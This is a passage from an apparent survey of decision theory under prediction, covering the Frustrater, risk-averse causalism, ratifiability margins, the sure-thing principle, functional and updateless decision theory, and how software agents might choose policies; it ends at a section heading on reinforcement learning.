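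The causalist can lose money before she reaches the boxes. In a later case of Spencer's, an agent may enter a room where she gets $35 or a room where she faces the Frustrater. A causalist knows that she would take a box in the second room and expects to get only about $7.50 from it, so she takes the $35. Like the buyer in the Adversarial Offer who pays on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale, she distrusts her own later choice. *Frustration and Delay* describes a similar loss with larger prizes. One of two boxes contains a million dollars, and a brain scan has already determined which box the agent will end up taking. She can take a box now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. The causalist declines the $1,000 and foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer, with no other benefit.

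### A risk-averse causalist

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, replies that the envelope is attractive because it is safe, and that causal theory can allow for this by using Lara Buchak's theory of risk. To value an option, the agent starts with the utility of its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r leaves the probability unchanged, the result is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse agent might use r(p) = p², which gives less weight to the better outcomes.

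Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the Frustrater foresaw the envelope and a 25% chance for each box. Box A then has a 75% chance of containing at least $50 and a 25% chance of containing $100, so it is worth

50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

Box B is worth the same. The envelope is worth 40, so this causalist takes it. Without the squares, each box would be worth 50.

The result depends on her beliefs, and settling on the envelope changes them. If she becomes 90% sure that the Frustrater foresaw the envelope, each box is worth 45.25 and she would rather have a box, so the envelope remains unstable. Solomon finds that if she deliberates to equilibrium, she is indifferent among the three options and about 85% likely to take the envelope. He thinks this is enough. An argument that she must take the envelope would have to rely on how badly people who take a box usually do, and causalists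 already refuse to count that kind of evidence in Newcomb's problem. Causalists who think risk aversion is irrational can instead dismiss the envelope's appeal as a familiar mistake.

Solomon extends the idea to Paul, who can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Suppose his death is worth −1,000, a world without psychopaths is worth 100, and he starts out 95% sure that he isn't one. Pressing is then worth 45 by ordinary causal theory but −7.25 with the squared weights (−1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95²), so a risk-averse Paul doesn't press the button.

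Risk aversion doesn't help the man in Damascus. As Solomon points out, both cities carry the same risk in the original story. With the fare included, the squared weights make staying worth 10(1 − p)² and fleeing worth 10p² − 1, and these are equal at p = 0.55, just as before. Risk aversion doesn't favor Ahmed's coin toss either, because the toss is as dangerous as choosing a city. Solomon counts these limits in his explanation's favor, since he would be suspicious of one that covered every case. But the toss and the envelope seem to appeal to people for the same reason, which is that the predictor has made the other options worse for whoever picks them. If the envelope held a lottery ticket with a 40% chance of $100, a risk-averse causalist with the beliefs above would value it at only 16 and take a box. Yet the ticket would pay $40 on average, against $7.50 for a box.

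### Choosing first between groups

Schwarz suggested keeping the man out of Homs by testing groups of options as well as single ones and choosing from the best group that passes. This method works less well against the Frustrater. If the agent knows she will take one of the boxes but has no idea which, each box looks worth $50. The pair passes because the envelope is worth only $40. The envelope fails on its own because an agent who has settled on it expects to find $50 in each box. She therefore discards the envelope and picks a box, which Spencer and Wells consider irrational.

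The figure of 50 relies on the same averaging that Plommer criticized in mixed acts. It assumes that her eventual pick is unrelated to where the money is, but the Frustrater has probably foreseen her pick. This error hardly matters in the case with Homs, because the pair looks worth −0.5 and really brings about −1, and both values are far better than torture. In the travel-cost problem, neither city passes alone, so the only group that passes contains both, and the man may still go to either.

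### Scoring an option by its margin

David James Barnett, in *Graded Ratifiability* (2022), turns the ratifiability test into a score that shows how well an option passes or how badly it fails. Define the margin of A over B as

margin of A over B = U(A | dA) − U(B | dA)

where dA is again the decision to do A. Between two options, the agent should prefer A if its margin over B is greater than B's margin over A. An option that fails the test has a negative margin, but one failure can be smaller than another.

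In the travel-cost problem, the margins are the shortfalls already found, −8.8 for staying and −10.8 for fleeing, so the man should stay. Each margin uses the probabilities he would have after deciding, so the answer doesn't depend on p or change as he makes up his mind. The rule also supports Egan's judgment about Mary, which the plain test could not do. On Joyce's numbers, shooting falls short by about 16.7 and refraining by about 7.9, so she should refrain.

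Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, argues for the same rule when there are two options. Causalists accuse evidentialists of managing the news, which means choosing an act because it would be a welcome sign of how things already stand. Gallow agrees that this is a mistake, but thinks causalists overreact by ignoring everything an act indicates. He thinks an agent should consider "improvement news", which is what an act indicates about how much good it will do compared with the alternatives. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that taking both boxes will improve matters by $1,000 and that taking one will make them $1,000 worse, so she takes both.

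Ralph Wedgwood's version (2013) gives each state of the world a benchmark, subtracts it from the value of each act in that state, and weights the results by the probability of each state given the act. If the benchmark is the average value of the available acts, this agrees with Barnett's rule when there are two acts. In the travel-cost problem, the two acts average 4.5 wherever Death is, since (0 + 9) ÷ 2 and (10 − 1) ÷ 2 are the same. Subtracting 4.5 from every value leaves staying ahead of fleeing by the fare, as it was for the evidentialist, which is why the man gets the evidentialist's answer. In Newcomb's problem, the benchmark is 1,000,500 if the opaque box is full and 500 if it is empty. Subtracting it removes the good or bad luck that the evidentialist counted and leaves only the $1,000 that the agent can control.

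### When there are more than two options

The rules disagree once the man has a third option, even a trivial one. Suppose two equally good roads lead to Aleppo. Barnett and Gallow compare options in pairs, so staying beats each road by the same amount as before, and the man stays. With Wedgwood's rule and a plain average as the benchmark, fleeing is counted twice. The benchmark becomes 6 if Death is in Damascus and about 2.7 if he is in Aleppo. Staying now scores about −5.9 and taking either road about −3.6, so the man flees. A second road to the same city is a poor reason to flee. A different benchmark might avoid this result, but the theory would then need a way to choose one.

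Comparing in pairs has its own difficulty, which Gallow illustrates with three boxes and a predictor who is right 80% of the time. If she foresaw P, she put $50 in R. If she foresaw Q, she put $150 in P, and if she foresaw R, she put $100 in Q. The other boxes are empty in each case. The comparisons of margins come out as follows:

| Comparison | Difference between the margins |
|---|---|
| P is better than Q | 115 |
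| Q is better than R | 80 |
| R is better than P | 15 |

Barnett recognizes that his rule produces cycles like this one. Gallow considers cyclic preferences irrational and adds a procedure for removing them, modeled on a voting method by Nicolaus Tideman. The agent lists the comparisons from strongest to weakest and strikes out any that would complete a cycle with those above it. Here she drops the preference for R over P and ranks the boxes P, Q, R. If equally strong comparisons conflict, she may choose any option that ranks first under some reasonable way of breaking the ties. An average benchmark also puts P first, but ranks R above Q. Abelard Podgorski's *Tournament Decision Theory* (2022) also reaches its verdicts by comparing options in pairs, and treats these comparisons as matches in a tournament.

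An agent who follows Gallow's procedure takes the envelope when facing the Frustrater. Suppose the Frustrater is right 90% of the time. If she decides on box A, it is expected to be worth 32.5 less than the envelope. If she decides on the envelope, it is expected to be worth only 10 less than box A. The two boxes tie, so no cycle arises.

Using margins only when no option is ratifiable would be a form of what Spencer and Wells call lexical ratificationism. They object that such theories treat ratifiability as if it were infinitely valuable. In their version of Skyrms's three-shell puzzle, the only ratifiable shell contains $1 if the predictor foresaw that choice. Each of the others contains $9 if she foresaw it being chosen, and is unratifiable only because its neighbor then contains $10. An agent who insists on the ratifiable shell, which ranks last by margins, gives up $8 to avoid regretting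 the loss of $1.

Ranking by margins doesn't always avoid the terrible option, though. Gallow, commenting on Schwarz's case, agrees that the man should go to Aleppo or Damascus instead of being tortured in Homs. But if the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, Gallow would send him to Homs, because torture would then be 10 better than the gas, while an unpleasant evening in Aleppo is only 9 better than going to Homs. The man would be tortured even though he could go to Aleppo and almost certainly find no gas there.

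### Newcomb's problem again

Spencer and Wells's second case, the Semi-Frustrater, tests how much these rules differ from evidential theory. One of two boxes contains $100, and the agent presses a white or a black button to open the matching box. The Semi-Frustrater put the money in the box it expected her not to open. She gets an extra $5 for pressing with her right hand. But the Semi-Frustrater based its prediction on a scan of half her brain, and its predictions are right 90% of the time for people who use their right hand and only 50% of the time for people who use their left.

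Whatever is in the boxes, pressing a button with the right hand earns $5 more than pressing the same button with the left. But people who use their right hand average 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, while people who use their left average $50. Spencer and Wells hold that the agent should use her left hand. Ranking by margins also favors the left hand. She has a weak reason (a difference of 10) to press a given button with her right hand rather than her left, and a strong reason (a difference of 70) to press one button with her left hand rather than the other with her right. These preferences form a cycle, and ranking by margins discards the weak ones.

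An agent who uses her left hand gives up a certain $5 because of what her choice indicates about boxes she can no longer affect. Causalists think people make the same mistake when they leave a thousand dollars behind in Newcomb's problem. The abstract of *Loopy Decisions* groups the theories of Wedgwood, Gallow, Podgorski and Barnett as "Hindsight Decision Theory", and argues that Newcomb's problem is no less a problem for them than for evidential theory. The paper's alternative keeps causal theory and avoids instability by restricting what counts as an option. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine Newcomb's problem with the Frustrater to show how hard it is to defend both taking two boxes in the first and taking the envelope in the second, as Spencer had done with Wells.

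Gallow answers that the right-handed options have a similar flaw. Someone who presses white with her right hand is confident that pressing black would have been far more than $5 better. Gallow adds that being worse than some alternative in every state can't always rule an option out. If God offers a person as many days in heaven as the number she names, every number is worse than a larger one, but surely she may name one. Spencer and Wells can also say that everyone facing the Semi-Frustrater chooses in a room with $105 in it, so the left-handers weren't simply luckier. This separates the case from Newcomb's problem, but it supports only one verdict and not the rule, because the margins don't depend on how much money is in the room.

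### The sure-thing principle

Any rule that avoids the causalist's wavering must also violate a principle that the statistician Leonard Savage made central to decision theory in 1954. Suppose someone is offered a bet on whether the world ends tonight. If it ends, no money will change hands, so she can ignore that possibility and ask only whether she should accept if the world goes on. Gallow's *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* states a causal version. Let E be something the agent's choice does not influence, and suppose options A and B are equally rational if E is false. Then A is at least as rational as B if and only if it is at least as rational supposing E is true.

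Gallow calls a decision theory stable if it ranks all the options, without cycles, using only the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act. The ranking can't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to do each act. Evidential theory and Gallow's own theory are both stable in this sense. The proof that no stable theory satisfies the principle relies on two further assumptions. The first is that an option is irrational if even its best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every alternative. The second is that an agent who is neither risk-averse nor risk-seeking treats a sure amount like a gamble with the same expected value.

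The idea of the proof fits the story of Death. Let travel be free, and suppose there is a 10% chance that Death will go to Damascus whatever the forecast. Otherwise, Death goes where he foresaw the man would be, and he is never wrong. If Death is going to Damascus regardless, fleeing is clearly better. If he isn't, the two cities are perfectly symmetrical, so they tie. By the sure-thing principle, fleeing is better overall. The man's expected values are:

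| | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| Having decided to stay | 0 | 10 |
| Having decided to flee | 9 | 1 |

We can now add a state that has some probability if the man flees and none if he stays, and in which both acts have the same payoff. The principle lets him ignore this state because it doesn't favor either act. But including it moves both numbers in the bottom row toward that payoff and closer together. A stable theory that keeps the principle must therefore give the same ranking however one shifts or stretches a row. Subtracting 1 from each number in the bottom row and multiplying the results by 1.25 gives 10 and 0. The table is then symmetrical, so staying and fleeing must tie, which contradicts the ranking of fleeing above staying.

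In the travel-cost problem, the same stretching would make the shortfalls of 8.8 and 10.8 equal. A stable theory that kept the principle would have to treat the fare as irrelevant to the choice between the cities. Ranking by margins avoids this, but only by letting irrelevant possibilities count. Suppose that half of the men who flee already have an illness that will kill them tonight, before they could travel, and that none of the men who stay have it. A man with the illness gets 0 whichever city he chooses. Fleeing now falls short by 5.4 instead of 10.8, while staying still falls short by 8.8, so by this ranking the man should flee, whereas the evidentialist still stays. The illness has reversed the ranking, even though his choice makes no difference if he has it and he would hate to learn that he does.

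Gallow also proves a version of the result for a weaker principle, which applies only when A and B lead to the same outcome if E is false. The proof assumes that an agent can ignore a hopeless option without affecting the choice among the others. Ordinary causal theory violates that assumption. In Gallow's example, door P always gives the agent $100, door X always costs her $100, and door Q holds $101 if the predictor foresaw X and is otherwise empty. The predictor is certain to be right. According to causal theory, an agent who currently expects to choose X has reason to choose Q, but if she does, she will find it empty. Gallow therefore prefers to give up the sure-thing principle. A causalist who finds the case of the man with the illness more troubling than the case of the doors can instead keep the principle and reject the assumption.

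### The Utility Cycle

Ranking by margins and orthodox causal theory agree when there are two options and one of them would look better whichever the agent chose. Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, shows that this small area of agreement is enough to lose an agent money. The case is called the Utility Cycle. A predictor who is right 80% of the time has put $100 in one of three boxes and a bill for $100 in another:

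| | Foresaw A | Foresaw B | Foresaw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Take B | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Take C | −100 | 100 | 0 |

If the agent can choose only between A and B, then B is worth $70 more than A, whether we suppose she takes A or B. In the same way, C beats B and A beats C.

She asks an assistant to fetch a box, say A. The assistant offers to fetch B instead for $60, and says that C is no longer available. Switching looks $70 better, so she pays. If she had asked for B, the assistant would have offered C, and if she had asked for C, it would have offered A. Knowing this in advance doesn't help her, because she will pay to switch whichever box she names. The boxes break even on average, so she loses an average of $60 each time. She could have had the same box without the $60 fee by asking for it at the start and refusing to switch.

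Causalists can't blame this loss on their circumstances, because an evidentialist who faces the same boxes is indifferent between them, never pays, and breaks even. The case also seems to break the rule that adding an irrelevant option should not make a bad choice acceptable. Gallow recalls a joke about a man who orders steak over chicken, then switches to chicken when he hears that there is also fish. Similarly, box A is unacceptable when B is the only alternative, but if any box is acceptable when all three are on offer, adding the third has made A acceptable.

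Gallow avoids the problem by denying that the third box is irrelevant. When only A and B are available, the agent has reason to prefer B. When C is added, she prefers A to C and C to B, which gives her a new reason to prefer A to B. So an added option counts as irrelevant only if it creates no new cycle with the old ones. With this restriction, Gallow's theory never violates the rule. Orthodox causal theory can still conflict with the rule in other cases, because merely duplicating an option can change how likely the agent thinks she is to take each one.

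The repair preserves the principle, but the agent still loses the $60. Gallow accepts the loss and compares it to a tragedy of the commons, in which herders who each act sensibly together ruin the pasture. The agent who names a box and the agent who later considers switching are like two people who can't hold each other to a plan. Gallow adds that evidentialists lose money in other sequences of choices. An evidentialist playing a version of Newcomb's game on behalf of an orphan would let the organizers take $60 from the orphan to avoid hearing what is in the boxes, because she knows that hearing it would change her choice. The comparison with the commons suits a person who can't control what she will want in five minutes, but it is a weaker excuse for a program's designer, who can often decide beforehand that the program will refuse to switch.

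## Choosing a policy in advance

A designer who writes a program before Death fills in his appointment book can influence the entry by choosing the program's policy, but a man who meets Death afterward is too late to influence it. Some theorists conclude that an agent should evaluate whole policies, including how each one affects the forecast, and then follow the best one. They disagree about why an agent who starts thinking only after the forecast should also follow this advice.

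### The best policy against each predictor

In the travel-cost problem, let q be the policy's probability of staying. A perfect act predictor sends Death wherever the man ends up, so he always dies, and he also pays the fare whenever he flees. The policy is therefore worth −(1 − q), which is highest, at 0, when he always stays.

Against a sampling predictor, the man survives if his draw and Death's come out differently, which has probability 2q(1 − q). He pays the fare with probability 1 − q. The policy is therefore worth

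V(q) = 10 × 2q(1 − q) − (1 − q) = −20q² + 21q − 1

The slope of this curve is 21 − 40q, which is zero at q = 0.525. The policy is then worth 4.5125, while the ratifiable mixture of 0.55 is worth 4.5. To see why they differ, split the slope into two parts:

21 − 40q = (11 − 20q) + (10 − 20q)

The first part is the advantage of staying over fleeing when Death's probabilities are held fixed. The second is the effect of making Death more likely to go to Damascus when the man's own probabilities are held fixed. The ratifiability test uses only the first part, which is zero at 0.55. The second part is −1 there, so the man would gain by staying a little less often, which would make Death less likely to go to Damascus. At 0.525 the two parts are 0.5 and −0.5, so they cancel.

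The gain is tiny because the fare is small. If the fare were 8 instead of 1, the ratifiable policy would be to stay with probability 0.9, which is worth 1, while the best policy would be to stay with probability 0.7, which is worth 1.8.

If q is above one half, a threshold predictor sends Death to Damascus and the policy is worth 9(1 − q). If q is below one half, it sends Death to Aleppo and the policy is worth 11q − 1. Both values rise toward 4.5 as q approaches one half. At exactly one half, the policy is worth 4.5 whichever city Death goes to, so the best policy is to flip a fair coin.

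| Predictor | Ratifiable policy | Best policy | Value of best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect act predictor | None | Always stay | 0 |
| Sampling predictor | Stay with probability 0.55 | Stay with probability 0.525 | 4.5125 |
| Threshold predictor | None | Stay with probability 0.5 | 4.5 |

A best policy exists in all three cases, but a stable one exists in only one. The same method works for a man who doesn't know which predictor he faces. If he gives probability r to a perfect act predictor and the rest to a sampling predictor, his best probability of staying is 0.525 + r ÷ [40(1 − r)], until this reaches 1 at r = 0.95. For instance, if he is 90% sure that Death foresees the draw, he should stay with probability 0.75, and this policy is worth 0.125 on average.

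### Binding oneself beforehand

A causalist can accept these answers if he chooses before the forecast. Suppose he can irrevocably bind himself to a policy, perhaps by paying a guard to take him wherever a device selects. If Death will learn of the arrangement, the arrangement helps cause the entry in the book. The policy's causal expected utility against a sampling predictor is therefore V(q), so he should bind himself to q = 0.525.

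Once Death has made the forecast, the same arrangement can no longer affect the entry, and a causalist evaluates it like any other mixed act. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, imagine a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth. A causalist would never have a reason to bind herself to taking one box in this case, because the prediction precedes all her choices.

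Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish predictors from mere signs by considering whether an agent would accept an offer to bind herself in advance. In a standard example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A causalist who would bind herself to taking one box before the predictor examines her would still refuse to bind herself not to smoke, because not smoking would not protect her from cancer. They conclude that the two problems differ in a way that should affect the agent's choice even when nobody has offered to bind her.

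An agent who can't bind herself may do badly even without a predictor. In an example from Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, which Meacham discusses, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, and finishes within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she will lose 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Accepting one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so she accepts every piece and ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused them all.

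Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself rather than the theory she followed. Meacham rejects this, as he rejected the excuse about coins, because an agent with extra options faces a different problem. He proposes a rule that doesn't require binding. The agent uses her initial probabilities and utilities to rank complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face. She then does what the best strategy prescribes, which is in effect what she would have bound herself to do.

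Meacham admits that the rule has odd results. Under it, an alcoholic who likes the company at a bar should go there even if she expects to drink once she arrives, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. The rule evaluates a policy on the assumption that the agent will keep to it.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, finds another gap. When a causalist applies the rule, the recommended choice depends on whether the prediction is in the future from the agent's initial point of view. But an agent stripped of all her evidence doesn't know the date. If her probability that the prediction is still to come is below about 0.001, then under the rule she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

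### Choosing the output of a procedure

Functional decision theory avoids the question of dates. Its supporters regard an agent's decision as the output of a procedure that may also run elsewhere, for example in a predictor's model of the agent. The agent asks which output would have the best results if every instance of the procedure produced it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the formula

functional expected utility of A = Σ P(S | do(procedure outputs A)) × u(A, S)

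Here "do" means that the agent imagines setting the procedure's output to A and changing everything that depends on the procedure, including any forecast based on it, to match.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. Two working calculators that add 6,288 and 1,048 both show 7,336, although neither affects the other. They expect the man's act and an accurate forecast of it to match in the same way, so they tell him to stay and save the fare. If the procedure can output a mixture and Death samples from it, the same reasoning leads to a probability of 0.525.

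Functional decision theory can recommend an act that is worse than its alternatives whatever has been predicted. In a case from *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Death perfectly predicts whether the agent will be in Damascus, in Aleppo or on Mount Olympus, and waits there. Surviving in either city is worth 1,000 and dying there is worth 0. Climbing Olympus is expensive, so surviving there is worth −1, but dying there is worth 500 because the agent first gets to talk with the gods. Whatever Death has predicted, going to Aleppo is better than climbing Olympus. But because the prediction is always right, agents who go to Aleppo get 0, while those who climb get 500. Functional decision theory therefore recommends climbing, which standard versions of causal decision theory cannot do.

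### How evidential theory differs

An evidentialist would also climb Olympus, and would also stay in Damascus when facing an act predictor, but for a different reason. Evidentialists take into account every correlation between the act and the world, whatever produces it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the example of a blackmail letter. A woman has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumor is true. He writes to her if and only if either the rumor is false and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the rumor is true and she will not pay.

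Once she has the letter, the evidentialist pays, because paying would mean she has no termites. The functional theorist refuses, because her procedure's output affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites. Comparing policies supports refusing. If the chance of termites is t, a woman who never pays loses $1,000,000 × t on average, and a woman who always pays loses that amount plus $1,000 × (1 − t).

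An evidentialist can avoid the loss by choosing a policy before the letter arrives, because a policy of paying is not evidence about termites. She also needs to choose a policy in the travel-cost problem when the predictor samples. Comparing policies, she chooses to stay with probability 0.525. If she then compares acts, knowing her policy, her act gives her no further evidence about Death's separate draw. Staying is worth 4.75 to her and fleeing 4.25, so she prefers to stay, as the causalist does.

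### Which processes run the same procedure?

Functional theory needs an account of which things in the world depend on the agent's procedure. The account has to cover imperfect copies, since few predictors run the agent's exact code. It also has to say what would be true if a fixed mathematical function had a different output, which is logically impossible. *Cheating Death in Damascus* concedes that no full theory of either problem exists, but holds that the answers are clear in the cases it discusses.

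One of those cases, Egan's story of the button that kills all psychopaths, is less clear because the answer depends on how psychopathy is modeled, and the formula doesn't determine which model is right. The paper assumes that being a psychopath is a matter of how one would act in various situations. Paul's procedure then determines whether he is a psychopath, so he should not press the button. But the paper also mentions another model, in which psychopathy is a condition that partly controls what he does. Pressing would then be a sign of the condition, as smoking is a sign of the lesion, and the argument against pressing would no longer apply.

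Predictors raise the same difficulty. Suppose Death forecasts from the man's birthplace, because people born in Damascus nearly always stay. As with the lesion, the man's reasoning has no influence on the forecast. If Death instead simulates the man's thoughts, then under functional theory the forecast depends on them. Many real forecasters fall between the two, for example by fitting a statistical model to thousands of similar people. Two such forecasters could be equally accurate, and the right policy would still depend on how each one works.

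### Following the policy when the moment comes

Suppose the man adopts a policy of 0.525 and his device selects Aleppo. His information about Death has not changed, and it still looks better to stay, by 0.5. With a fare of 8 and a policy of 0.7, staying would look better by 4. If he stays whenever this happens, his real policy is to stay every time, which is worth 0. The ratifiable mixture of 0.55 removes the temptation and is worth only 0.0125 less than the policy of 0.525.

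The philosopher Edward McClennen held that a rational agent can simply carry out an earlier resolution. Greene objects that this doesn't help an agent who first hears of the prediction after it was made and so never made a resolution. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, an online essay, treats keeping to the policy as "cooperating with your past self", which it considers separate from decision theory. This makes the advice easier to accept, but someone who feels no obligation to a past self can ignore it.

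Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and which functional theory generalizes, requires the agent to follow the policy it chose. The agent chooses a complete rule from observations to acts, using the probabilities it had before it observed anything, and doesn't reconsider the rule after an observation. In the travel-cost problem, the result of the draw is an observation. The agent evaluates "go to Aleppo if the device selects Aleppo" as part of the whole policy, so it disregards the advantage that staying seems to have after the draw.

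The hardest test is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the first box only if she expects the agent to take that box alone. Causalists and evidentialists take both boxes, and since she foresees this, they usually find the first one empty. As Meacham notes, an agent who takes only the first box, whatever is in it, will usually find a million dollars there. But if the predictor makes a mistake and leaves that box empty, this agent gets nothing, even though it can see a thousand dollars in the second box. Supporters accept this as a rare loss under a good policy. Critics can reply that the agent knows the rare case has occurred and gains nothing by acting as if it had not.

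An updateless agent also needs the probabilities it had before any evidence, whereas causalists and evidentialists can work from the agent's present beliefs. Poorly chosen starting probabilities will mislead an updateless agent permanently. A designer can supply them for a narrow task, but it is much less clear what they should be for an agent that meets problems of every kind.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the related question of when an agent will keep its own properties over time. Earlier work on agents that had to prove their actions acceptable ran into Löb's theorem, which limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. Demski and colleagues instead consider agents that maximize expected utility, and sketch basic results for several versions of updateless theory. The question matters because a causal program that can rewrite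 itself and expects to face a predictor has a reason to replace its decision rule before the forecast. Its designer therefore can't assume that the original rule will last.

Cooper and colleagues offer a way for a causalist to follow the best policy without changing theories. They start from the uncertainty that led Neal's causalist to take one box, about whether one is the original or the predictor's copy. Suppose Death runs one copy of the man. If the man is the original, staying is better than fleeing by 11 − 20q. If he is the copy, his act decides where Death goes, and staying is better by 10 − 20q. With even odds, the two acts are equally good when

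½(11 − 20q) + ½(10 − 20q) = 0, which gives q = 0.525

These are the two parts of the slope of V(q), so the best policy is now also ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues extend this method to many other kinds of dependence between agent and predictor. The method requires the forecast to change continuously with the policy, so it doesn't cover a threshold predictor. It may also accept too many policies. In one of their examples, a prisoner's dilemma between twins, three policies pass the test, including the worst one available.

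### Is it fair to judge a theory by its earnings?

The main argument for choosing policies is that agents who do so end up with more. Critics usually reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that someone could design a problem to favor any theory, such as one where a predictor pays only those who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice she expects, however the agent reaches it, so any agent who predictably takes one box gets the million.

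Greene argues more generally that a test of a theory is fair only if the rewards don't depend on which theory the agent holds. If a demon kills everyone who follows causal decision theory, that is no evidence against the theory, just as poisoning every patient who takes a flu drug would not show that the drug fails. Greene then compares decision theory to an experiment and asks what the experimenter should vary. If the experimenter varies the act in Newcomb's problem and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If the experimenter instead varies the agent's decision theory and lets the prediction vary with it, the theories that recommend taking one box earn far more.

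The second method favors no theory in the original Death in Damascus, because almost everyone dies whatever theory they follow. If one city is more pleasant, the better theory is the one that sends people there, which in the travel-cost problem means staying. The method also supports paying for Ahmed's coin toss. But Greene holds that if the prediction came before the agent existed, the experiment measures only the merits of whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. This is a serious limit when evaluating a person, but not for a software designer, who needs to evaluate what produces the agent.

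Evidentialists use the argument from earnings most often, but they don't always earn more. Meacham describes a case from Arntzenius in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Whichever she hears, the evidentialist backs the Red Sox, because that bet wins more if she wins and loses less if she loses. Over the ten games she loses $7 on average, while the causalist backs the Yankees and gains $7. An evidentialist who chose her policy before hearing from the predictor would also back the Yankees.

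Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, gives a case that doesn't depend on such announcements. The agent sees the result of a coin toss and publicly says "up" or "down". A demon who has foreseen her strategy then guesses how the coin landed. The agent's payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
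| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "up" after heads. After tails, the evidentialist says "down", because the demon will have foreseen it and will guess tails, which gives her 44. But this strategy reveals how the coin landed every time, so she averages (40 + 44) ÷ 2 = 42. Someone who follows Gallow's version of causal theory says "up" both times. The demon then has to guess at random, and the average is 127.

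Followers of Gallow's theory earn less than evidentialists in Newcomb's problem, so Weatherson doesn't conclude that Gallow is right. Evidentialists would earn more here too if the prize of 400 were below 60, even though that prize doesn't affect the choice after tails, where the two theories differ. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't consistently use earnings as an argument against their rivals, and suspects that the same holds for any theory that evaluates a choice only by what can still happen. Weatherson exempts functional theory, which isn't of this kind. An agent who compared the two strategies before the toss would take the prize of 400 into account and pick whichever strategy earned more. Weatherson thinks theories like this one fail for other reasons, especially when a usually reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake.

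Claims about earnings also need a defined measure. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers often say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes imagining an intervention that makes a whole population follow a theory, perhaps through education, and measuring the average result. Installing the same program on many machines comes close to that experiment, though the result still depends on whether the predictors learn of the new program before making their forecasts.

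### What a software agent can use

Binding is the simplest method for software, because the designer can write the best policy's probabilities into a program that never reconsiders a draw. If the predictor makes her forecast after the program is written, ordinary causal decision theory is enough for the designer to choose the policy. If the predictor can't foresee the draw and the designer doesn't know how the predictor uses the probabilities, a fair coin is a sensible default, since it loses only 0.0125 against a sampling predictor and nothing against a threshold predictor.

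A program that will meet problems its designer did not foresee has to compare policies itself. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small agent that does this. For each policy on a list that includes mixed policies, it calculates the lowest expected value under the hypotheses it can't rule out, then picks the policy with the highest result. They tested it on a Newcomb's problem with $10 in the opaque box and $1 in the transparent one. It took one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both when it was below, which is the best policy. They report that it also chose optimally in a version of Death in Damascus with unequal cities. The agent was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment shows that such a program can calculate a good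 policy when it has a correct description of the predictor.

Planning for the worst case can sacrifice a lot of value. In the travel-cost problem, a program that can't rule out a perfect act predictor would always stay, and so give up about 4.5 if Death was only sampling. Aryal and colleagues found a similar loss in a separate task in which the better of two options sometimes hid a disaster. When disasters were possible in only 1% of the simulated worlds, their cautious agent typically fell 39.6 short of the best achievable total, compared with 0.4 for an agent that used correct probabilities.

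A program that reasons in the functional or updateless way also has to know how each forecast depends on its policy. For software, engineers can investigate part of this by finding out which version of the program the predictor has and when she obtained it. Suppose she samples from an old version that stayed 70% of the time, and nothing the new version does can affect her forecast. Death will then be in Damascus with probability 0.7, so the new version should flee, which is worth 6. Once she obtains the new version, always fleeing is worth −1.

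## What reinforcement learning settles on

Many software agents learn a policy by trial and error instead of calculating one from a description of the problem. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and shifts toward the actions that have brought high rewards. It can do this without being told whether to follow causal or evidential decision theory. Its eventual behavior against a predictor depends on how it learns and on what the predictor knows.

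### An environment that responds to the policy

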